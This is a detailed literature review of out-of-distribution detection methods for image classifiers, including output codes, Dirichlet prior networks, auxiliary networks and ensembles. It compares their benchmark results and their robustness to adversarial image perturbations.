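*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (Shalev, Adi and Keshet, 2018) borrows redundancy from communication theory but replaces the bits with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, so related words have similar lists. Existing language tools supply several embeddings for "dog", each trained on different text or by a different method. The network has up to five branches, which share most of its layers, and each branch learns to predict one embedding of the correct label.

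If eᵏ(y) is the k-th embedding of the label y and fᵏ(x) is the output of branch k, the loss is

L = Σ ½ (1 − cosine of the angle between eᵏ(y) and fᵏ(x))

The classifier picks the label whose embeddings are closest to the outputs overall. The OOD score uses the lengths of the outputs instead:

S(x) = −Σ ‖fᵏ(x)‖²

The loss depends only on the angle, so it does not directly reward long outputs for familiar images. Shalev and colleagues still found that outputs were shorter for misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. This supports the idea that a score should take the length of the outputs into account, though they leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

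These are the AUROC figures. In the speech test, the network learned 23 spoken words and had to detect seven others:

| Trained on | OOD inputs | Softmax baseline | Ensemble of five | One embedding | Five embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 spoken words | Seven other words | 0.827 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.913 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
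| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.760 | 0.777 |

Five embeddings beat the ensemble in five of the seven tests, including CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and need only one shared network. Averaged over all seven, the AUROC was 0.843 for the baseline, 0.863 for one embedding and 0.878 for five. A single embedding, which has no redundancy, therefore gave more than half of the improvement. The experiments change the targets and the score together, so they don't show how well the length of the output would work as a score with ordinary labels.

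In the last two tests, the method did worse than the baseline. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to classes that the datasets share. For example, trucks make up 10% of CIFAR-10 and also appear in CIFAR-100. But a detector that can't separate the trucks at all and separates everything else perfectly still has an AUROC of 0.95. The overlap also affects every method, so it doesn't explain why the embeddings did worse than a plain softmax classifier on the same images.

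### The missing near-OOD tests

The standard near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (*Towards Open World Detection*, 2025). There appears to be no published test of error-correcting output codes on these benchmarks from 2024 to 2026.

Later work on the codes has had other aims. *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses them to limit the damage from wrong labels when a model labels its own training images. Kumoi and colleagues study errors among known classes. The closest recent work is *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026), which uses the redundancy of Hadamard codes to detect attacks and disturbances in systems that locate objects or label each pixel. This task differs from detecting a new kind of object, because a disturbed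 image of a pedestrian still shows a known class.

In the older tests with CIFAR-100 images, Klimo and colleagues used a short code in a single network, and Shalev and colleagues used word embeddings and did not measure the distance to a codeword. None of these papers reports near-OOD results for the design that did best on noise and clothing, which used long codewords, a separate network for each bit and little error correction.

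## Do the detectors hold up against inputs altered on purpose?

Small changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can completely change a network's output. An attacker can alter a familiar image, such as a stop sign, until the classifier misclassifies it, or alter an OOD image until the detector classifies it as familiar. In either case, the detector is useful only if it flags the altered image.

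Researchers limit how much an attack may change an image. Some limit the change to each pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. Other researchers limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### Why old attacks are not enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it. A detector that catches only attacks designed for other systems may be catching them because they weren't designed to evade detection. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are wrong.

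A detector that withstands an adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but better ones greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences.

Often the original attack had failed because the defence made the network's gradients useless. Gradients show how each pixel affects the output, and most attacks follow them to find harmful changes. Without useful gradients, these attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a weak defence look strong.

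### Prior networks and altered familiar images

In principle, a Dirichlet prior network is harder to fool than a softmax classifier, because the attacker has to change the predicted class and also keep the precision high. This constrains the size of the logits as well as their differences.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well detectors catch deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images. They measured the "joint success rate", the share of attacks that both change the model's answer and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags. A joint success rate of 0.5 means that the attack has succeeded, because the detector does no better than a coin flip.

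The first attacks were not designed to evade the detector. The stronger ones still had a joint success rate above 0.9 against a plain network and against dropout, because the networks were more certain about the altered images than about the originals. Against a prior network trained with CIFAR-100 outliers, the rate reached 0.8. The rate peaked at 0.15 when the training outliers also included altered images. This extra training did not harm the detection of natural OOD images, and the classification error was 8.2%, compared with 8.5% without it.

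The next attacks aimed to swap the two most likely classes while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. They produced the target class almost every time against the plain network, but only 45% of the time against the ordinary prior network and 40% against the prior network trained on altered images. Malinin and Gales concluded that, with suitable uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks are not a great security concern.

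That was premature, partly because the comparison was uneven. The attack on the prior networks had to reproduce a whole Dirichlet distribution with two classes swapped, while the attack on the other networks only had to match a list of class probabilities. In 2019, Malinin and Gales found that the simpler goal gives the stronger attack on prior networks too.

The 2019 paper also changed the training. With the reverse-KL loss, the network can learn to give the right class and a low precision for the same image. With ten classes, the target is (101, 1, …, 1) for an ordinary image and (2, 1, …, 1) for an altered one. The correct class is the most likely in both, but the precision, which is the sum of the target's values, drops from 110 to 11. The attacker now has to overcome training towards both the right answer and high uncertainty.

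On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack's joint success rate was 0.25 after 1,000 steps, while it had reached 0.5 against the other networks. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, but the attack still took much more computation than it did against the other networks. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely.

A joint success rate of 0.25 is still poor protection, because at that threshold the detector also rejects a quarter of ordinary images. The networks had also trained only on a single-step attack that takes little compute, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that training on a weak attack does not protect against stronger ones. Malinin and Gales left two well-known stronger attacks to future work.

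### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of Dirichlet network, including attacks that aimed directly at the differential entropy. In one test they altered CIFAR-10 images to look OOD, and in another they altered house numbers to look familiar. The figures are AUPR, with an overall change of at most 0.5:

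| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 images altered | House numbers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network (reverse KL) | 0.544 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Posterior network | 0.818 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Distilled from an ensemble | 0.828 | 0.289 | 0.208 |
| Evidential network | 0.803 | 0.217 | 0.346 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by only about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

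The paper describes OOD inputs as the positive class, but its scores fit the opposite convention. With larger changes, several scores fall to 0.154, the lowest possible AUPR with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as positives and 26,032 house-number images as negatives. Under that convention, a random ranking would score 0.28, so six of the eight scores for attacked inputs in the table are worse than chance.

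The prior network was already weak before the attack, unlike the one Malinin and Gales trained, so this experiment is weaker evidence about well-trained prior networks. But the other three networks started with much higher scores, and those scores also collapsed.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried attacks meant only to change the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, larger changes were usually harder to detect. With equal numbers of original and altered images, chance is an AUPR of 0.5 and the worst possible value is 0.307. The posterior network scored 0.669 at a radius of 0.2 and 0.312 at a radius of 4, so it rated nearly every heavily altered image as more familiar than the originals. This is probably because pushing an image firmly into the wrong class also gives that class a lot of evidence. On motor measurements, where density models work better, the same type of network detected the largest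 changes almost perfectly, with an AUPR of 0.990.

### Robust decisions can be wrong

Kopetzki and colleagues then used randomised smoothing to measure how stable the detectors' decisions were. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. If the majority is large enough, no attack can reverse the decision by changing the input within a certain radius. This guarantee covers only the smoothed detector.

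At the lowest noise level, the prior network correctly certified 83.2% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar but only 3.7% of house numbers as OOD. For the posterior network, these figures were 23.6% and 99.3%. Both networks had thresholds chosen for accuracy on validation data, but the added noise evidently pushed their scores to one side of those thresholds.

Training with noisy images gave the posterior network a better balance, 63.3% and 93.4%, with an average certified radius of 0.26 for each group. Training on attacks against the uncertainty was less successful. At a higher noise level, the prior network trained this way certified every house number as OOD but no CIFAR-10 image as familiar, because it had become robust by flagging every input as OOD.

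### The claim for output codes

Verma and Swami had a plausible argument for output codes as a defence. An attacker can fool a one-hot classifier by changing one logit, whereas a code with widely separated codewords requires changes to several bits. They attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based method, and reported these accuracies:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
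|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 0.929 | 0.515 |

Tramèr and colleagues point out that in another reported result, accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attack could change each pixel value by 0.5. This should have been a warning that the attack was failing to find changes that would have fooled the classifier. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so such an attack can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell ten classes apart from identical images.

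They traced the problem to the way the code calculated probabilities, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Attacking the networks' outputs more directly, with a more suitable loss, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% at a limit of 0.031. Repeated attempts aimed at each of the wrong classes brought it below 5%. The original paper had reported 57% for the same limit.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, set themselves a harder task. Their attack had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random. They used 16-bit codes for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a 32-bit code for 32 types of traffic sign. Each bit had its own branch of the network, although the branches shared their first six layers. The table gives the success rates of the strongest attacks and the typical change per pixel value,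 calculated from the reported distortion:

| Images | Ordinary labels, success | Ordinary labels, change | Code, success | Code, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.6 levels | 98.6% | 3.1 levels |
| Traffic signs | 81.5% | 1.9 levels | 93.3% | 2.9 levels |
| MNIST | 78.0% | 13.9 levels | 72.3% | 19.5 levels |

The code usually forced the attacker to make a somewhat larger change, but it rarely stopped the attack. The attacks differ slightly between rows because the new one, which pushes individual bits towards the target codeword, was used only on the codes. An older attack adapted to the codes succeeded on only 42.3% of traffic signs, so testing with that attack alone would have made the 32-bit code look much safer.

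Weak attacks on CIFAR-10 produced less confident predictions than ordinary images did. The wrong class had an average probability of 0.546, compared with 0.908 for the right class on ordinary images. When Zhang, Tondi and colleagues required more confidence, the average rose to 0.993, with a success rate of 82.7%. They counted an attack as successful at this level only if every bit agreed with the target codeword by a set margin, so a detector that rejects images whose bits do not exactly match a codeword would still have accepted all the successful images.

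### Which gains from codes lasted?

Gradient masking offers little protection against an attacker who cannot see the network's weights, because such an attack does not use the network's gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), the attacker knows some of the training images and can query the defended classifier for labels. The attacker trains a substitute on those labels, then alters images to fool the substitute, hoping they will also fool the original.

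Against this attack, the output code did worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, it improved accuracy on altered images by an average of 6.8 percentage points. This gain is modest and far smaller than one would expect from the original PGD results.

The code in this test had no reject option. Of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues compared, the only two with large gains on CIFAR-10 could both reject suspicious images. Mahmood and colleagues think rejection also helps by depriving the attacker of labels for training the substitute model. One of the two defences accepts an image only if several classifiers all agree, much like a code that allows no errors. It raised accuracy against one attack by 66.7 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points.

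A better code matrix, or separate networks like those of Fentham and colleagues, could make the bits more varied and so make it harder for one change to flip many of them. But variety alone is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of ordinary classifiers trained to differ from each other, and reduced its accuracy from a reported 48% to zero.

Error-correcting output codes can also be combined with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Any gain should then be measured against an ordinary network trained on the same altered images, because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

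### An auxiliary network with a certificate

An auxiliary network can provide a mathematical limit on what an attack can achieve. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combine a classifier with a separate binary network, in a system called ProoD. If r(x) is the binary network's probability that x is in-distribution, and cₖ(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, the final probability is

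pₖ(x) = r(x) cₖ(x) + (1 − r(x))/K

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1. So if r stays below some limit R for every allowed change to x, the final confidence stays below

R + (1 − R)/K

With ten classes and R = 0.2, the limit is 0.28, even if the attacker has complete control of the classifier's output.

To find R, Meinke and colleagues use interval bound propagation. They give the binary network the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take, instead of a single image. Suppose one pixel value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, another lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and a unit calculates twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.77 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.19 = 0.83. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on r.

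The true value never exceeds the limit, but the limit can be far too high because the method treats each unit's range as independent of the others. If a later unit subtracts two copies of the output above, the true result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.06 to 0.06. These errors grow as layers are added. An earlier certified detector used this method on the whole classifier, which restricted it to shallow networks and about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD needs the bounds only for the binary network, so the classifier can have any architecture.

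The binary network learns from training images and outliers:

L = E_in[−log r(x)] + E_out[−log(1 − R(x))]

R(x) is the calculated upper limit on the output around each outlier, so training lowers the worst-case output, not just the output for the unaltered image. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities, while the binary network stays fixed.

All the weights in the binary network's last layer are negative, so r falls towards zero if an input moves far from the data and the previous layer's outputs grow. This avoids the rising confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

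### What the certificate covers and costs

The certificate covers only OOD images altered within the chosen limit on each pixel value. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out altered in-distribution images, because making a classifier robust to those usually lowers its accuracy. An attacker can still alter an image of a stop sign so that the classifier misclassifies it as another sign.

The certified limit on the confidence can also be too high to be useful. If the binary network mistakes an unaltered wolf for a familiar dog, with r = 0.9, the limit is at least 0.91, which is correct but doesn't help detect the wolf. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends, as the binary network does, on well-matched outliers.

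There is also a trade-off with ordinary detection. The training loss treats familiar and OOD inputs as equally common and assumes the worst case for the outliers, so r tends to be low even for familiar images. Meinke and colleagues can correct this by adding a constant Δ to the binary network's logit, which raises r for every input. Here is an example with ten classes:

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
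| Familiar image: r | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Familiar image: confidence if the classifier gives 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| OOD image: upper limit R | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| OOD image: highest possible confidence | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With Δ = 3, familiar images get sensible confidences again, but the guarantee for the OOD image is much weaker. Detection of unaltered outliers need not get worse, because the classifier has learned to give them nearly equal class probabilities. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in this ordinary detection compared with outlier exposure.

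### What must an attacker change at the same time?

| Detector | To make a familiar image pass as another class | To make an OOD image pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet prior network | Change the largest logit and keep the precision high | Raise the precision |
| Auxiliary network using the classifier's features | Move the features to where another class normally lies | Move the features to where any class normally lies |
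| Separate auxiliary network (ProoD) | Change the classifier's answer and keep r high | Raise both r and the classifier's confidence |
| Output code with distance d that corrects t errors | Change at least d − t bits | Change enough bits to come within t of any codeword |

When a familiar image starts with exactly the right codeword in a 16-bit code with distance 8, the attacker needs to change at least five bits if the code corrects three errors, and all eight differing bits if it corrects none. An OOD image may need no change, since a code that corrects several errors already accepts many unaltered OOD images.

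Output codes impose the most conditions on an attacker who starts with a familiar image, but that doesn't necessarily make them the hardest to attack, because one alteration can satisfy many conditions at once. The same features affect every logit of a prior network, and the branches of a coded network respond to the same pixels.

The problem is clearest for an auxiliary network that takes only the classifier's features as input. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could get past many detectors by making an altered image's internal features match those of an ordinary image from another class. If the match is close enough, both the classifier and the auxiliary network must give the two images similar outputs. A separate network that takes the image as input avoids this weakness, but without a certificate the attacker can still try to fool both networks at once.

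## Which methods are most reliable when compared?

No published study appears to test Dirichlet prior networks, auxiliary networks and output codes under one protocol. The available comparisons each cover only some of the methods, and none includes output codes. In these comparisons, ensembles perform most consistently. Dirichlet networks trained without outliers often do worse than an ordinary softmax classifier, and a confidence branch helps on CIFAR-10 but mostly not on harder datasets.

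### Why separate papers can't settle the ranking

An ordinary softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.727 in Tang and colleagues' tests and 0.878 in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. Tang and colleagues' Dirichlet network reached 0.876, well above their own baseline but slightly below Bitterwolf and colleagues' baseline.

Differences between the classifiers explain part of such gaps. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy along with AUROC and AUPR, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for finding its own errors. They also recommended comparing each new detector with the softmax probabilities of the same classifier. This comparison helps, but a detector has more room to improve on the softmax probabilities of a weak classifier than on those of a strong one.

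The choice of training outliers also makes methods harder to compare, because changing the outliers alone could change how the methods rank. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outlier exposure, using either 300,000 web images or 15 million photographs as the outliers. The smaller set gave better detection, apparently because it overlapped more with the OOD test images in the network's feature space.

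Some published results don't fit the standard benchmarks because the networks were trained on datasets that the benchmarks use for testing. Malinin and Gales trained their CIFAR-10 prior network with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, but CIFAR-100 is now one of the two standard near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10. Their later CIFAR-100 network used TinyImageNet as outliers, and *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, uses TinyImageNet as a near-OOD test set for CIFAR-100. Testing either network fairly on these benchmarks would require retraining it with other outliers.

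The choice of score also varies. Manchingal notes that Bayesian models typically use mutual information and ensembles use variance, which makes systematic comparison harder. Even the results in a single paper's table may come from different experiments. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares a new detector with 22 others on datasets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but takes the comparison figures from the original papers and a public leaderboard. The 22 include several methods based on distances between features, but no Dirichlet networks or output codes.

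### Dirichlet networks, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The broadest recent comparison under one protocol is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper about a software library of the same name. They tested 23 uncertainty methods, with three training runs each, and scored inputs with each method's own measure of distributional uncertainty. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, while the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights. The near-OOD images for ImageNet show objects outside its thousand classes, many of them chosen to resemble those classes. The far-OOD images are textures and wildlife photographs. These are some of the AUROC figures:

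| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single classifier, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
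| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Both Dirichlet networks did worse than the single classifier in every comparison. The evidential network's deficit was about as large as the variation between runs on far out-of-distribution inputs for CIFAR-10, but much larger on ImageNet. The posterior network did little better than chance on ImageNet. It had to fit a separate density model for each of the thousand classes using only 16 features, which may be too few to keep so many classes apart.

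These results depend on settings. Hofman and colleagues gave the evidential network's KL penalty a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, and other weights might have done better. A later version of the posterior network had an AUROC of 0.220 on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, so it ranked the OOD image as more familiar than the in-distribution image in 78% of pairs. That network was also far worse than the others at classifying images when allowed to reject some, so its low AUROC may reflect poor training more than the design.

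The last two rows of the table use the same ten trained networks but different scores. The credal score takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, considers every list of probabilities within those ranges, and subtracts the lowest entropy among these lists from the highest. With two classes, if the networks' probabilities for "dog" run from 0.4 to 0.9, the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If they run from 0.48 to 0.52, the score is less than 0.001, so an image is not treated as unfamiliar when every network gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. One network whose probabilities differ from the rest is enough to widen the range, but would change an average over ten networks only slightly. Changing the score improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 by 0.017, more than half the improvement from using ten networks instead of one.

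In an earlier ImageNet benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether any method yields two scores that each respond to only one source of uncertainty. They reimplemented Bayesian, evidential and other estimators and found no such pair. This is evidence against the main promise of Dirichlet networks, that they can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

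Neither benchmark seems to include prior networks trained with outliers. The closest to a fair test of these networks is the distillation study by Malinin and colleagues, in which prior networks beat ensembles on CIFAR-10 but did worse in all but one comparison on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Malinin and colleagues attribute the worse results to badly chosen outliers. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and it is unknown how such a network would do with a thousand.

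### Auxiliary networks and the epinet

Zhang and colleagues tested DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch on four datasets. The AUROC figures and accuracies are:

| Training data | Near, softmax | Near, branch | Far, softmax | Far, branch | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.929 | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.778 | 0.689 | 77.3% | 76.6% |
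| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.791 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.852 | 0.839 | 76.2% | 75.6% |

The confidence branch still beat the softmax on CIFAR-10, one of the ten-class datasets that DeVries and Taylor used, but it almost always did worse on datasets with a hundred classes or more. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, improved on the plain softmax in all eight comparisons and left accuracy unchanged.

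One reason is that predicting mistakes becomes a poorer substitute for OOD detection as mistakes become more common. With the 23% error rate on CIFAR-100, even a perfect predictor of mistakes could reach an AUROC of only 0.88, compared with 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The branch's score of 0.716 is far below 0.88, so this explains only part of the failure.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared an epinet, an evidential network and several simpler methods on CIFAR-10. One of the OOD sets contains 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. These are the AUROC figures:

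| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.1% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Evidential network | 82.0% | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 |
| Epinet | 89.0% | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.900 |
| Ensemble of five | 95.3% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 87.1% | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.1% | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
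| Ray's system | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

The epinet matched the ensemble on house numbers with much less computation, but not on the CIFAR-100 classes. Its advantage over the softmax is hard to interpret because its classifier was also more accurate. Training seems to have been uneven in general. A network with an added dropout layer reached 93.0% accuracy, while the same network without it reached only 87.1%, well below the 95% that Zhang and colleagues got with the same type of network.

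Ray's system uses a small auxiliary network that receives three numbers about each image: the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class average, and the entropy of the class probabilities. It learns to output 0.05 for familiar images and 0.95 for outliers. The training outliers were house numbers and noise, and the test used new examples from the same two sources. Only the score of 0.908 on CIFAR-100 classes measures performance on a new source.

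In Ray's results, training with noise alone detected house numbers about as well as training that included them, with an AUROC of 0.922 compared with 0.916. Ray argues that real outliers are important and says that leaving house numbers out lowered this AUROC to 0.891, but the paper's table lists 0.891 for the CIFAR-100 classes. The result is surprising because noise is usually a poor training outlier, but a network that receives only three summary numbers has little opportunity to memorise what noise looks like.

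The paper's title refers to CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together. Removing it raised the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948, but each figure comes from a single run. The version with CenterLoss ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five runs, so the evidence that CenterLoss is harmful is weak.

*VOLTA* uses auxiliary losses, which are extra terms in the training objective, rather than auxiliary networks that judge an input. Its full version has four: one separates the top two classes, a reconstruction loss reconstructs a representation of the class, a diversity loss keeps the classes' representations apart, and a contrastive loss draws images of the same class together. Removing any one of them made no significant difference, though three runs per version could easily miss a small effect. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was between 0.826 and 0.836 without the reconstruction,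 diversity or contrastive loss, compared with 0.833 for the full version. Unlike Hendrycks and Gimpel's decoder, the reconstruction loss doesn't rebuild the image, and the detector doesn't use the reconstruction error.

*VOLTA*'s comparison with other methods is less informative. Its classifier uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods were trained only on CIFAR-10. Despite this advantage, VOLTA detected CIFAR-100 images less well than Monte Carlo dropout (0.802 against 0.842). The paper acknowledges that the baseline it calls a posterior network is a mixture of bell curves fitted to an ordinary classifier's features.

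### Are simple feature distances better?

Measuring how far an image's features lie from the training features needs no special training, so it is a natural alternative to all three families, but its results are inconsistent. The Mahalanobis distance came last on CIFAR-100 classes in Ray's comparison, at 0.575. In *VOLTA*, which Ray co-authored, it scored 0.856 on the whole of CIFAR-100, ahead of all but one method in the main comparison. The two papers used different networks, and the choice of features can also affect the results. Ray's own system, which uses features from an early and a late layer scaled to the same length, lost about 0.01 of average AUROC when it used the late layer alone.

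*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates deep ensembles as the gold standard and places three single-pass methods that measure distance or density in feature space in the top tier for OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues' results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, one of the three, DDU, nearly equalled the ensemble on near-OOD inputs and beat it on far-OOD inputs. But on ImageNet, it scored 0.681 on near-OOD inputs, almost 0.1 below the single classifier. Another of the three, DUQ, was slightly worse than the single classifier on CIFAR-10.

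The ensemble did at least as well as the single classifier in all four of Hofman and colleagues' tests, but its gain on near ImageNet inputs was only 0.006. Training the ensemble took about 25 hours on one processor, compared with 3 hours for a single network.

### What each method requires

| Method | Needs outliers? | Retrains the classifier? | Extra networks | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
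| Dirichlet prior network | Yes | Yes | None | 1 |
| Evidential network | No | Yes | None | 1 |
| Posterior network | No | Yes | A small density model per class | 1 |
| Random prior network | Only for the blurred version | No | A target and a predictor, often in several pairs | 2 per pair |
| Epinet | No | No | One small network, partly fixed | 1, plus many through the epinet |
| Confidence branch | No | Yes | One branch | 1, or more if it alters the input |
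| Abnormality module | Yes, distorted copies | Yes | A decoder and the module | 1 |
| Second classifier (Zhao and Cao) | No | No | One | 2 |
| Output code with separate networks | No | Yes | One per bit | 16 or 32 |
| Ensemble | No | No | Usually 4 to 9 | 5 to 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | No | None, but it stores training features | 1 |

The accuracy figures below come from different papers, so they give only a rough idea of how each method affects accuracy. The datasets listed are the training data in OOD tests.

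| Method | Effect on accuracy | Largest dataset | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet prior network | From 0.5 points higher to 3.5 lower on CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Near chance on CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100 |
| Evidential network | 5 points lower on CIFAR-10 in Ray's test | ImageNet | Treats ambiguous inputs as unfamiliar |
| Posterior network | Worse on ImageNet when it may reject images | ImageNet | Near chance on ImageNet |
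| Random prior network | None | TinyImageNet | Finds smooth unfamiliar images easy to imitate |
| Epinet | 2 points higher on CIFAR-10 in Ray's test | ImageNet | Misses whatever the classifier's features omit |
| Confidence branch | 0.2 to 0.7 points lower | ImageNet | Worse than the softmax on CIFAR-100 |
| Abnormality module | Unclear | Digits and speech | No tests on photographs |
| Second classifier (Zhao and Cao) | None | 100 ImageNet classes | Little gain if the second network is small |
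| Output code with separate networks | Rejects 0.2% to 15% of familiar digits | Handwritten digits | Accepts most clothing images if it corrects many errors |
| Ensemble | Usually higher | ImageNet | Tiny gain on near ImageNet inputs |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | None | ImageNet | Fails where new and known classes share features |

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think that better benchmarks and scores would not solve the basic problem, which is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is right, rather than whether the input comes from the training distribution. Their tests with ambiguous photographs and striped textures showed how the two can differ. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, logit-based scores also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 ImageNet models.

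A related argument is that a network's features need only separate the classes it was trained on. When a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was given photographs of dogs, their features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on new classes that resemble ImageNet's. They call the remaining error irreducible.

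Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most feature directions don't help recognise a given kind of OOD input. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a known OOD set, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. This may be one reason the Mahalanobis distance performs so differently between studies.

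They also argue that the usual remedies fail:

- *Distributional uncertainty.* With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model would become certain of its weights, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a test with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse.
- *Outlier exposure.* It improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which a classifier should still recognise.
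- *An extra class for outliers.* A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- *Density models.* Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs detects the others with an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.921, because it simply flags larger numbers.

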